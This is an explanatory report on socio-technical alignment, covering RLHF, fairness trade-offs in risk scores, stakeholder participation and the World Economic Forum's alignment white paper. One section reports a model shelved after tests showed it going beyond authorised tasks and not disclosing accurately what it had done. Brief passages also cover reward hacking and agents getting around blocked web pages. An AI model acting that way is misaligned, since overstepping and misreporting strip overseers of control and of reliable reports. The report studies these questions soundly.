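# Socio-technical alignment and the continuing involvement of stakeholders in specifying what AI systems should do

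## What socio-technical alignment means

Socio-technical alignment is an approach to deciding what artificial intelligence (AI) systems should do and making sure that they do it. People who take this approach hold that a mathematical objective alone cannot specify the right behaviour, because that behaviour depends on whose interests count, on the setting in which people use the system, and on judgements that change over time. So they consider the people, organisations and rules around the software as well as the software itself, and they want the people a system affects to have a say in the standard it has to meet.

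### Alignment and its two tasks

Alignment is usually defined as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, as in the survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). This definition doesn't specify which humans, and humans disagree. A more careful definition is the degree to which an AI system does what it ought to do, by a stated standard and for stated people. A chatbot that flatters its users may be well aligned to the standard "users rate the answer highly" but badly aligned to "users end up better informed".

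Aligning an AI system involves choosing what it should do, which philosophers call the normative task, and building it to do that reliably, which is the technical task. Either can fail while the other succeeds. Ji and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game with a coin to collect in each level. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent often ran to the end anyway and ignored the coin. The researchers knew what they wanted the agent to do, but training had taught it something else. The normative task can fail even when the software works as specified. For example, a benefits agency could ask for software that finds as many fraud cases as possible, get it, and discover that it had asked for the wrong thing.

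In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel addresses the normative task. He compares aligning a system with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, desires or interests, or with human values. These can differ even within a single request. Someone with chest pain who asks a chatbot for herbal remedies has given an instruction to list herbs, but intends to stop the pain, may well prefer to avoid doctors, and has an interest in reaching a hospital. For groups whose members hold different moral views, Gabriel argues that the central challenge is to find fair processes for choosing which values to encode, rather than to identify the true moral theory.

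Gabriel doubts that engineers can work on the technical task while others settle the normative one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives a practical reason. Data about different alignment targets vary in how easy they are to collect and how reliable they are, so the choice of target affects which techniques will work. Instructions, for example, are easy to record, but evidence about someone's long-term interests is scarce. Even so, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that work on the normative side was comparatively rare, and more often conceptual than developed into steps a developer could follow.

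### How a developer states its wishes

A specification is any statement of what a system should do. Developers have three main ways of giving one, and they often combine them.

An objective function is a formula that turns each outcome into a number, and training adjusts the system to increase that number. For a delivery robot, the formula might award 10 points for each parcel, subtract 1 for each minute and subtract 100 for each collision, but include no penalty for throwing parcels over the gate. Ji and colleagues explain that developers usually have to settle for such a proxy because it is easy to measure and optimise, while what they really want is not. When a system scores well on the proxy but badly by human standards, researchers call it reward hacking.

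Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models use human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two answers to the same question and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. A common method fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by 2 points. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The raters' judgements, including their faults, thus become the standard for the language model. Ji and colleagues note that raters bring the biases of their own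 cultures, that some may give false ratings on purpose, and that some tasks are too hard for them to judge. A single reward model may also fail to represent the values of a diverse society.

A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, is a developer's written rules for its models, in ordinary language. It may specify whose instructions take priority, what the model must refuse, and which considerations the model should weigh when no rule fits. The text has no effect until someone uses it in training, for instance by instructing raters to apply it or having another model grade answers against it. Outsiders can read and object to a written rule more easily than a set of ratings, but words such as "harm" still need interpreting case by case.

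Whichever form the specification takes, someone at the company chooses the formula, the raters or the wording. Much of the theory leaves this out. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that most technical discussion assumes one person and one agent, and call for serious thought about "social value alignment" as well.

### Where "socio-technical" comes from

The term "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining. After the Second World War, output in the newly nationalised pits was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism averaged 20%. The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for new working practices that would raise productivity without heavy investment. In 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, found one when he went back to his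 old colliery in South Yorkshire. His colleague Eric Trist recounts this in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Trist dates the first written statement of the idea to his own 1950 paper, but later writers usually cite the study that he and Bamforth published in 1951.

The usual method was longwall mining, in which machines worked a long face of coal, each man had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work. In the new seam, the miners had organised themselves into small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. Trist concluded that an organisation's economic performance and its workers' satisfaction depend on the "goodness of fit" between people and equipment, and that engineers should stop designing organisations around what the machinery seemed to require.

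*Alternative Work Organizations*, a later Tavistock study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, quantified the claim by comparing two longwall units in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. One had 38 men in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. The other had 41 men in one group, who rotated tasks and shared their pay equally. In the divided unit, the men who undercut the coal were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some of it for the next shift to dig out. That unit spent 32% of its time on extra work caused by disorganisation or stoppages, compared with less than 1% in the unified unit. Absence was 20.0% in the divided unit and 8.2% in the unified one. After an allowance for differences in the coal and the haulage, the divided unit reached 78% of its potential output and the unified one 95%. Machinery alone can hardly explain a gap like that,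 though this is only one pair of coal faces, and the researchers claimed to have shown the direction of the effect, not its size.

### What the idea adds to talk of AI

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) applies the idea to an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Computer scientists have proposed many conflicting measures of whether such an algorithm is fair.

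Suppose the agency screens two groups of 1,000 claimants each, with 100 fraudsters in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups the algorithm flags 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants, so it treats the groups alike by that measure. But 45 of the 125 people flagged in the first group are innocent (36%), compared with 49 of the 65 flagged in the second (75%). The algorithm therefore treats the groups very differently when measured by how likely a flagged person is to be guilty. Kudina and van de Poel argue that choosing between the measures requires knowing which injustices are likely in this setting and which people most need protection from them.

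Even with a well-chosen measure, a fair outcome also depends on how the agency handles the cases it flags. It matters whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether managers care more about finding fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether claimants can object, add evidence, and appeal to somebody independent. Two agencies could run identical software, and one could ruin innocent people while the other caught its mistakes within a week. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, which Kudina and van de Poel's article also mentions, a tax agency's system wrongly placed many citizens in high-risk categories.

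Changing the rules around a system can therefore achieve some of what people expect from changing the system itself. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which two greedy agents must share a cake and their owner wants an equal split. If either agent can cut the cake and take what it likes, it takes everything. If the agent that cuts must choose last, its own greed leads it to cut equal halves, so the owner gets the desired result without making the agents less greedy. However, the example assumes that an equal split is the right result, while in the welfare case people would argue about what the right result is.

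In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf complain that policy documents often leave "sociotechnical" undefined and that some technologists use the word to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's job. They argue that it refers to a method for explaining how technologies turn out in practice, and is not a synonym for "ethical" or "good". For policy, they think the main consequence of this approach is that developers' responsibility extends to what happens after release.

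### Two meanings of "socio-technical alignment"

Writers use "socio-technical alignment" for two different things. In research on language models, it usually concerns socially desirable behaviour. The literature review *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) uses the phrase for the challenge of specifying, modelling and evaluating such behaviour across social contexts.

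In safety engineering and management, socio-technical alignment (STA) means a good fit between an AI system, its operators and their organisation, which is close to what Trist had in mind. Engineers traditionally describe risk as a list of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) adds a factor for STA that runs from just above 0 to 2. A good fit gives a value below 1, which lowers the risk, and a bad fit gives a value above 1, which raises it. The factor depends on how transparent the AI system is, how competent its operators are, and how strong the organisation's safety culture is. The paper applies this to a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Adding a monitor that checks the AI system typically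 lowers the risk given by the traditional equation, which has no term for untrained operators or managers who put speed before safety. The comparison is qualitative, so nobody yet knows whether STA can be measured well enough to be useful. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026) uses similar language about corporate research departments, where it finds an "alignment gap" between fast-moving AI tools and slow-moving organisations.

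Good fit between people and technology does not guarantee desirable behaviour. If a fraud unit's goal is to accuse as many people as possible, it may accuse more innocent people when its officials understand their software, trust it and work smoothly with it. Desirable behaviour depends more strongly on fit than fit does on desirable behaviour, since a correct warning protects nobody if no operator believes it. From here on, this report mainly discusses socially desirable behaviour, and considers fit where that behaviour depends on it. It uses "socio-technical alignment" to mean alignment as a property of the whole socio-technical system, with a standard that comes partly from social judgement.

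### Stakeholders, values and the right to decide

Trist called hospitals inherently socio-technical, and a hypothetical hospital can illustrate the remaining terms. The hospital installs a diagnostic system in its emergency department. The software reads chest X-rays, marks those that suggest a collapsed lung, and moves them to the top of the radiologist's queue.

A stakeholder is anyone who builds a system, uses it or is affected by it. The software's engineers, and the radiologists and emergency doctors who act on its marks, are direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without using it. They include patients, such as the man with a broken rib who waits an extra hour because the software has moved others ahead of him. He may not know that the software exists. The people with the most to lose are often indirect stakeholders, and a developer who talks only to customers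 will not meet them.

Stakeholders' concerns can be stated at different levels of precision. A value is a broad end, such as fairness. A norm is a rule of conduct that serves a value. Dönmez and Falenska describe norms as expectations tied to a particular role and setting, which people maintain partly through sanctions. In the hospital, one norm might be that staff should not miss serious illness more often in one group of patients than in another. A requirement is a testable demand on the system. An example could be that the software must find at least 95% of collapsed lungs on this hospital's own scans, with detection rates for women and men within two percentage points of each other.

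Every step down involves a choice that the step above does not settle, such as whether to compare old patients with young ones as well as women with men, or whether to require 95% rather than some other figure. With the same software, a higher figure generally means more false alarms, and each false alarm pushes the man with the broken rib further back. Fairness alone does not determine the number, since a radiologist, a patient and a hospital accountant could all sincerely value it and want different numbers.

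So it matters who sets the threshold. Participation is any involvement of stakeholders, from answering a questionnaire to sharing in the decision. Consultation is its weakest form, in which the organisation asks people for their views but keeps the decision for itself. If the hospital surveys 500 patients about how many false alarms they would accept, and the board may then set whatever threshold it likes, the hospital has consulted them. With the same survey, patients would share in the decision if their representatives sat on the committee that sets the threshold and the committee could not act without their votes.

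## Why a formal objective cannot settle what a system should do

The case for socio-technical alignment starts from four premises about formal objectives, meaning reward functions and other mathematical statements of what a system should achieve. The premises are that designers cannot write down everything they want, that the people a system affects want different things, that words such as "safe" have no exact boundaries, and that conditions change after release. If all four are true, somebody has to keep making judgements that no formula contains. Advocates usually add that the people affected should share in those judgements. This claim needs separate support, because a developer could accept all four premises and still prefer to make every judgement itself.

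### Incomplete objectives

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the principal-agent framework from economics. When one person (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), problems can arise because the agent wants something different or because the principal cannot see what the agent is doing. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and sorts alignment failures along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how closely the system's formal goal matches what its principals want, the information axis how well they can observe and check its behaviour, and the principals axis whose goals count. A system can fail even with a perfect goal if nobody can check its output, and it can serve one group at another's expense even if it is transparent.

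LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Nobody can observe future crimes, so developers train the software on past arrests, which he argues are a better measure of police activity than of crime. Suppose two districts have 100 burglaries each, but twice as many officers patrol the first and they make 20 arrests there, compared with 10 in the second. Software that learns from those arrests will rate the first district as twice as risky. If the police then send more officers there, next year's arrests will seem to confirm the forecast. Engineers could make the software much better at predicting arrests without correcting this error.

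A common technical reply is that designers don't need to write a complete objective, because the system can learn it. In an assistance game, one of the formal models that LaCroix discusses, a machine tries to achieve what a person wants but starts out uncertain about what that is. For example, a travel assistant might assign a 60% chance to its user wanting the cheapest flight and a 40% chance to the fastest. Booking the flight the user wants earns 10 points, booking the other earns none, and asking first deducts 1 point. Booking the cheapest flight without asking earns 6 points on average, while asking first earns 9, so an assistant that maximises expected points will ask.

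This reply is partly right, because a gap in the objective does no harm if the system fills it correctly. But the designers still choose whose wishes the system learns, what counts as evidence of those wishes, and how many points it loses for asking a question. For example, a system that learned exactly what a police chief wanted would still leave out the wishes of the residents of the first district.

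Incompleteness also matters less for some systems than for others. LaCroix points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, whose target is narrow and fairly easy to formalise. He proposes that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, as organisations use them in more settings, and as the people affected become more diverse. This is a claim about how the three axes interact, and he supports it with plausible cases rather than a proof or measurements.

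A perfect objective would not fix failures on the information axis. Economists distinguish several of these, and the hospital with the X-ray software could face all of them. Before buying the software, the hospital cannot fully assess how well it reads scans (hidden information). Once the software is running, radiologists cannot see how it arrived at a mark (hidden action). A patient who waited too long may be unable to prove to a court that the software caused the delay (non-verifiability).

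LaCroix concludes that dividing alignment into a normative and a technical task is too narrow, because both tasks concern the objectives axis. This slightly understates the normative task, since Gabriel's account of it already includes finding a fair process for choosing among people's values. LaCroix's point about information is stronger. Patients could help choose an excellent objective and engineers could implement it well, but the patients could not know this if the hospital kept its error records secret.

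### People who want different things

LaCroix observes that the more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, although the phrase "human values" suggests a common set. The shared set shrinks quickly. If each person has an independent 99% chance of accepting a rule, the chance that everyone accepts it is 37% among 100 people and about 1 in 23,000 among 1,000 people. People may still share broad values such as justice and welfare, but these are too vague to specify what a machine should do.

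Formal methods can work without unanimity, though, as parliaments and families do. LaCroix mentions jury learning, a technique that models several evaluators separately instead of averaging their judgements. A developer could then see, for example, that 70% of evaluators find a joke harmless while nearly everyone in the group it mocks finds it insulting, which an average would hide. Formal methods can therefore represent disagreement in considerable detail. But the developer still has to choose the evaluators and decide how much each judgement counts, and voting rules lead to paradoxes of their own.

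LaCroix expects the most serious conflicts to arise when the people a system affects, such as the residents of an over-policed district, are not the people who build, sell, regulate or use it.

### The arithmetic of fairness

People can also disagree when they accept the same data and care about the same value, as they might over the welfare-fraud algorithm. COMPAS is a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The American news organisation ProPublica called it biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because a similar share of those rated high-risk in each went on to reoffend. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that both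 claims were correct and that the first followed from the second.

Her result involves four quantities. The base rate, $p$, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

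A group of $N$ people contains $pN$ reoffenders, and the tool flags $TPR \times pN$ of them. For each reoffender whom it flags, it also flags $(1-PPV)/PPV$ people who do not reoffend. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ non-reoffenders in the group gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Suppose a tool has 80% precision and 80% recall in two groups of 1,000 defendants, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group it flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders, along with 100 other people, who make up 20% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders, along with 40 other people, who make up 5% of the 800 non-reoffenders. The equation gives the same results:

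$$1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.05$$

Someone who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be on the high-risk list in the first group as in the second, although the tool has the same precision and recall in both.

The designers could equalise the false-positive rates, but only by making something else unequal. They could flag only a random quarter of the people the tool would otherwise flag in the first group, which cuts recall there. Or they could loosen the criteria in the second group until the tool flags 20% of its non-reoffenders, which cuts precision there. Each cell in the table below gives the first group's figure, then the second's.

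| What the designers equalise | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 100 / 40 | 100 / 40 |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 5% / 5% | 25 / 40 | 400 / 40 |
| Recall and false-positive rate | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 100 / 160 | 100 / 40 |

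Choosing the option with the lowest total cost would still mean taking a side in the dispute. Chouldechova mentions estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone. Anywhere in that range, equal precision and recall gives the lowest total cost of the three options. But the total doesn't reflect how the costs fall on the two groups, which was ProPublica's complaint.

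The real groups differed less than these hypothetical ones, but enough to cause the same conflict. Chouldechova used data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and shows that the harm depends on how courts use the scores. If high-risk defendants get harsher penalties, unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. If they get extra support instead, a high score may be an advantage. LaCroix's warning about arrest data also applies to these reoffending rates. Official records show whom the police arrest again, so closer policing of one group could account for part of the difference.

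Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% should reoffend in each group, and likewise for every other score.
- People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
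- People who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

These conditions can all hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They can all approximately hold only if one of those exceptions approximately holds. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how to resolve the conflict.

They also note that the trade-off arises for human decision-makers as much as for algorithms. A panel of citizens assigning the scores by hand would face it too, so the theorem is no reason to replace mathematics with discussion. It would improve the discussion, because the panel's members would probably ask for all of these guarantees at once, and the proof shows that they have to choose, though not which to give up.

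### Vague words

Unlike "fair", which has several exact meanings that conflict, "safe" often has no exact meaning. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, compare this with an old puzzle about removing grains of sand from a heap one at a time, where no single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and something smaller. Similarly, a delivery robot on a pavement needs a minimum distance for passing pedestrians, but no particular centimetre separates safe from unsafe.

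Dobbe and colleagues connect three philosophical views of vagueness with three ways of guiding a design. Epistemicists believe that an exact boundary exists even if nobody knows where it is. An engineer with this view will collect more data, perhaps on how close a robot can come before pedestrians step aside, and infer their preferences. Ontic incomparabilists believe that no further facts could settle the question, and that pedestrians' comfort and customers' convenience have no common scale. They often defend the right to refuse a system outright. Semantic indeterminists believe that a word means what a community agrees it means, so wheelchair users and couriers may draw the line in different places. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with checks for equitable outcomes, such as whether robots collide with one group more often than another.

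Relying on evidence of people's preferences, refusing bad systems, and checking for fairness are each inadequate alone. Useful evidence of preferences can be scarce, or collecting it can require intrusive surveillance. Refusal may stop a bad system without leading to a better one. Fairness checks leave the underlying disagreement for someone else to resolve.

Their most useful distinction is between normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it, and normative indeterminacy, where people have not settled on a standard. An assistance game handles uncertainty well. The travel assistant can learn which flight its user wants because she already knows. But if a town has never decided how robots should share its pavements, a robot cannot discover the decision by watching pedestrians. Its designers could assign probabilities to possible rules, but that would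 treat a political decision nobody has made as a hidden fact.

A vague term can still have a formal rule, and legislators often write one. A voting age of 18 works well enough, although nobody suddenly matures on their eighteenth birthday. The town could likewise require robots to stay one metre away. But because the term is vague, evidence alone can't settle whether the distance should be one metre or 90 centimetres, so somebody has to choose and take responsibility for the choice. Dobbe and colleagues use the philosopher Ruth Chang's term "hard choice" for decisions between options that matter greatly but that no common measure can rank. Chang had a single decision-maker in mind. When the options favour different people, the outcome also depends on who has the power to choose.

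Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to provide channels for dissent, meaning feedback that is unlike any they have received before and that challenges the basis of the specification. An ordinary rating form does not allow this, because a resident can give the robot two stars for politeness but has nowhere to write that robots should not be on this pavement.

They call for such channels throughout development. When people decide what the robot is for, residents could question whether the street needs it. When developers choose what its sensors will detect, blind pedestrians could ask whether it will recognise a white cane. When engineers test it, shopkeepers could point out that the simulated crowds look nothing like a market day. Once the robot is in use, people need either "exit", the ability to avoid it, or "voice", the ability to get it changed. Voice matters more to pedestrians,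 who can hardly give up pavements, than to customers, who can switch to another delivery company.

Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that including more people makes it harder to agree on requirements that engineers can meet, and that dissent may persist. If it does, they want developers to keep open the option of not building the system. Their framework is conceptual, so its value depends on whether developers can involve stakeholders in this way in practice and will act on what they hear.

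### Changing conditions

Even a good rule can stop working after release. Suppose the base rate in the second group of defendants rises from a fifth to a third while the tool keeps its 80% precision and 80% recall. The tool's false-positive rate in that group then doubles from 5% to 10%, by Chouldechova's equation. A manager who monitored only precision and recall would miss the increase.

The manager should also monitor the false-positive rate and retrain the tool when it changes. It is hard to see how anyone could reliably notice such a change across thousands of cases without formal monitoring. But monitoring compares behaviour with a standard, and sometimes the standard needs to change. Residents who were happy with 20 delivery robots may object to 2,000, even if every robot still keeps one metre away. Using AI systems may also change people's preferences.

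The system itself causes some changes, as when the patrols it recommends produce arrests that are used to justify more patrols. Dobbe and colleagues add that laboratory data cannot fully capture the setting in which people will use a system. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs institutions that can keep correcting a system, because a fixed objective will eventually stop fitting its setting. This premise, too, applies more to a delivery robot, whose street changes from year to year, than to a system that predicts protein shapes, which depend on unchanging physics.

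### What researchers leave unstated

If researchers routinely stated what behaviour they wanted and whose judgements they relied on, other people could at least challenge those choices. Dönmez and Falenska examined how often researchers do this in computational linguistics, the field behind much research on language models. They took papers published between 2022 and August 2025 from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. According to their main text, they started with 37,260 abstracts, but according to their appendix, that was the number of entries, of which 34,135 had abstracts in English.

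Dönmez and Falenska kept the papers that matched at least two of seven keywords or word stems, such as "align", "moral" and "prefer", which left 1,089. They used software to sort these by topic and discarded topics such as medicine and code generation, which left 790. Three master's students then read the titles and abstracts and judged 497 papers to be about alignment, and 291 of those to address its social aspects. Removing ten papers that went beyond text left 281. A search for the word "sociotechnical" would have found almost none of them, since its stem appeared in only four abstracts in the archive for the whole period.

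Dönmez and Falenska found that in 69 of the 281 papers (25%), the abstract did not clearly state what behaviour the researchers were aiming for. "Underspecified" was the most common label, ahead of "safety" with 62 papers. They also report, without giving a count, that papers frequently left the target population underdefined. In the selected papers they read more closely, many researchers used people's ratings as a stand-in for social values without explaining why. Others took safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited a different population.

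The figure of 69 comes from abstracts, so some of those papers may define their target in the full text. The review also covers only English-language papers in one field. More importantly, researchers may be able to state a target that they have left unstated, so the count is evidence of a bad habit more than of a limit on formal methods. Clearer writing would help readers compare studies and object to them, but Dönmez and Falenska accept that it would not determine which values should govern a system.

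### A score for socio-technical alignment

Some engineers want to express the social side of a system as a number. Flehmig and colleagues do this by multiplying the traditional risk equation by an STA factor. The factor combines separate scores for the technology, the operators and the organisation, and has a maximum of 2.

The paper does not specify how to combine the three scores, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how to weight them. The result can depend heavily on this choice. Suppose the hydrogen station scores 0.6 for its technology, 0.6 for its operators and 1.5 for its poor safety culture. The average is 0.9, which would lower the estimated risk. But Flehmig and colleagues say that all three parts must be well aligned for the factor to fall below 1, so a simple average breaks their rule. Taking the worst score gives 1.5, which would raise the estimated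 risk by half. Two inspectors could therefore agree about everything they saw at the station and still disagree about whether its social side made it safer.

Multiplying by an extra factor also risks counting the same problem twice. Poorly trained operators, for example, are more likely to ignore a warning, but a careful analyst would already include that in the likelihood of an accident. Flehmig and colleagues concede that the traditional equation can capture such influences indirectly, but they worry that analysts will overlook them. A checklist might address that worry just as well. And if the multiplication sign has its usual meaning, the ceiling of 2 implies that even the worst-run organisation can at most double the risk, a limit the paper does not justify.

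The score also doesn't depend on whether people outside the organisation, such as the station's neighbours, know about the risk, accept it or had any say in it, although an analyst can include injuries to them among the consequences. If the managers, operators and software work together smoothly, the station could score well below 1 while the whole neighbourhood opposes it. In LaCroix's terms, the score covers some of the information axis and none of the principals axis. It may be useful for comparing designs within a plant, but it can't show that the plant is doing what it ought to do.

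LaCroix goes further and argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring misalignment is impossible in principle. He reasons that measuring the gap between a system's objective and the true one would require a formal statement of the true one, which could then be used to build a better objective. This seems too strong, because testers can find specific failures without such a statement, just as a teacher can recognise a bad essay without having a formula for a good one. LaCroix's reasoning does support the weaker claim that no score can certify a system as aligned with everything people care about. A bad result on a well-chosen test can still be reason enough to cancel a release.

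### Good rules and disobedient models

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, when it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before a planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

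Few people would dispute that an AI agent should stay within its authorised scope and report its actions truthfully. But if OpenAI had put that rule to citizens' assemblies in a hundred countries and every one had endorsed it, the endorsements alone would not have changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious objection to treating participation as a solution to alignment, because a model may fail to follow any specification, however legitimate the process that produced it. LaCroix makes a similar point about proposals to achieve alignment through fair procedures. Even if everyone accepts the procedure, the training objective may be a poor proxy for what they agreed on, and they may be unable to check the result. Checking is harder still when a model misreports its actions. Finding and fixing these faults takes testing, better training and technical controls on what the model can access.

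However, engineering could not settle how far an agent should go to complete a task, because the answer depends partly on whose interests count. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A user may be pleased when an agent finds a way around a blocked web page, but the website's owner, an indirect stakeholder, may have blocked it for good reason and might set quite different limits on the agent's authority. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

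Formal methods are therefore not enough to decide what a system should do, but people need them to discover that their demands conflict and to check whether a model follows the rules they eventually choose. The argument does not show that participation is enough either. It establishes that somebody has to make judgements, but not that the people affected would make good ones or that a developer would act on them. The case for including the people affected rests on two further claims: that they know things about a system's effects that its developers do not, and that people who bear a risk deserve a say in it. The blind pedestrian who asks about white canes illustrates both claims.

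## What the World Economic Forum, standards and laws ask for

Many organisations now advise companies to involve the people their AI systems affect. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024), for example, makes recommendations that run from the first idea for a system until well after its release. Some laws also cover such involvement, and they have more force than advice but generally require less of it.

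### Who wrote the white paper

The World Economic Forum is an international organisation that brings companies and governments together and is best known for its annual meeting in Davos. One of its expert groups, the Global Future Council on the Future of AI, wrote the 24-page white paper, which the Forum published on 8 October 2024. The paper lists 15 council members, six of whom worked at universities, including the co-chair, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden. Others worked for companies such as Google, IBM and Cohere, for foundations, or for the office of the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates. None is listed as representing a trade union, a patients' group or a consumer organisation.

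The white paper is advice, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. According to the paper's disclaimer, the Forum facilitated and endorsed the process behind it, but the results do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or its members.

### Three phases and four enablers

The council wants developers to consider human values throughout a system's life, which it divides into three phases, each with four actions. Suppose a bank is building a credit-scoring system to estimate how likely applicants are to repay a loan.

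During "conception and analysis", the bank would ask stakeholders which values matter, assess the ethical and social risks, turn the values into norms, and keep a range of stakeholders involved. During "design and development", its engineers would build the values into the system, specify how to keep data secure, test prototypes with users, and choose performance measures. During "deployment, operation and use", the bank would monitor the system, check that it stays reliable in varied conditions, collect user feedback, and audit its compliance with regulations.

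The actions for the first phase mention "stakeholders", but those for the other two mention only "users". The users of a credit-scoring system are the bank's loan officers, while the applicants are indirect stakeholders. A bank could therefore carry out every action in the later phases and consult only its own staff. The council wants more than this, because it recommends elsewhere letting users, including members of marginalised communities, influence development. But a busy project manager is more likely to copy the list of actions than the surrounding text.

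The council also describes four "enablers" that help organisations carry out this process:

- Frameworks and guidelines give developers a structure and examples of good practice.
- Human engagement includes continuing feedback, participatory design, ethical review boards, and teaching people enough about AI to take part.
- Organisational change means adapting a company's culture, training, policies and management.
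- Audits and assessments check the system against agreed standards. The council recommends both internal reviews, which can catch problems early, and independent ones, which are more objective. It wants companies to report the results to users, regulators and the public.

### Is being observed a form of participation?

The council includes inverse reinforcement learning under human engagement. In this technique, a system infers people's goals from a record of what they did in various situations. It searches for a reward function that would make those choices the best ones available.

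Many reward functions usually fit the same record of a person's choices. If a woman accepts a loan at 30% interest, she may think the terms are good, or she may have no other way to pay her rent. Even a function that gives every outcome a reward of zero fits, because then no choice is worse than any other. Designers have to add assumptions to pick one function, and the woman does not get to check those assumptions.

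Observation can still be useful. People do not always know what they want or say it honestly, and their behaviour may reveal a problem they would never mention in a meeting. But people who never apply because they expect a refusal leave no record. If the system observes loan officers instead of applicants, it will learn the officers' habits, including any prejudice.

Inverse reinforcement learning is better described as a source of evidence about stakeholders than as a way for them to participate. People being observed may not know it and have no way to object that all the options were bad, whereas people answering a questionnaire know they are being asked and can choose what to say. The method could become part of a participatory process if the bank showed applicants what the system had inferred and let them correct it.

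### From a value to a test

The most practical part of the white paper is a chain of four steps: value, norm, requirement and validation. For credit scoring, the value is fairness and the norm is non-discrimination. The requirement is to train the system on data that reflect the financial behaviour of different groups, audit it for bias, and measure its fairness. Validation means continuing to analyse those audits and measurements.

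The first three steps match the "values hierarchy" proposed in 2013 by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who also wrote about welfare fraud with Kudina. Designers can work down the hierarchy, as in the hospital example. They can also work up from any requirement by asking what it is for, which exposes requirements that serve no value. Van de Poel emphasises that designers have to justify each downward step, because the steps are not logical deductions.

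The white paper gives two norms for fairness. In the credit-scoring chain, fairness means non-discrimination, but in the list of actions for the first phase, it means equal access to services for all groups of users. These norms can conflict. A bank that accepts applications only through a smartphone app could score every application impartially and still exclude people without smartphones. Those people would probably prefer the second norm, but a bank that never spoke to them might not notice the difference.

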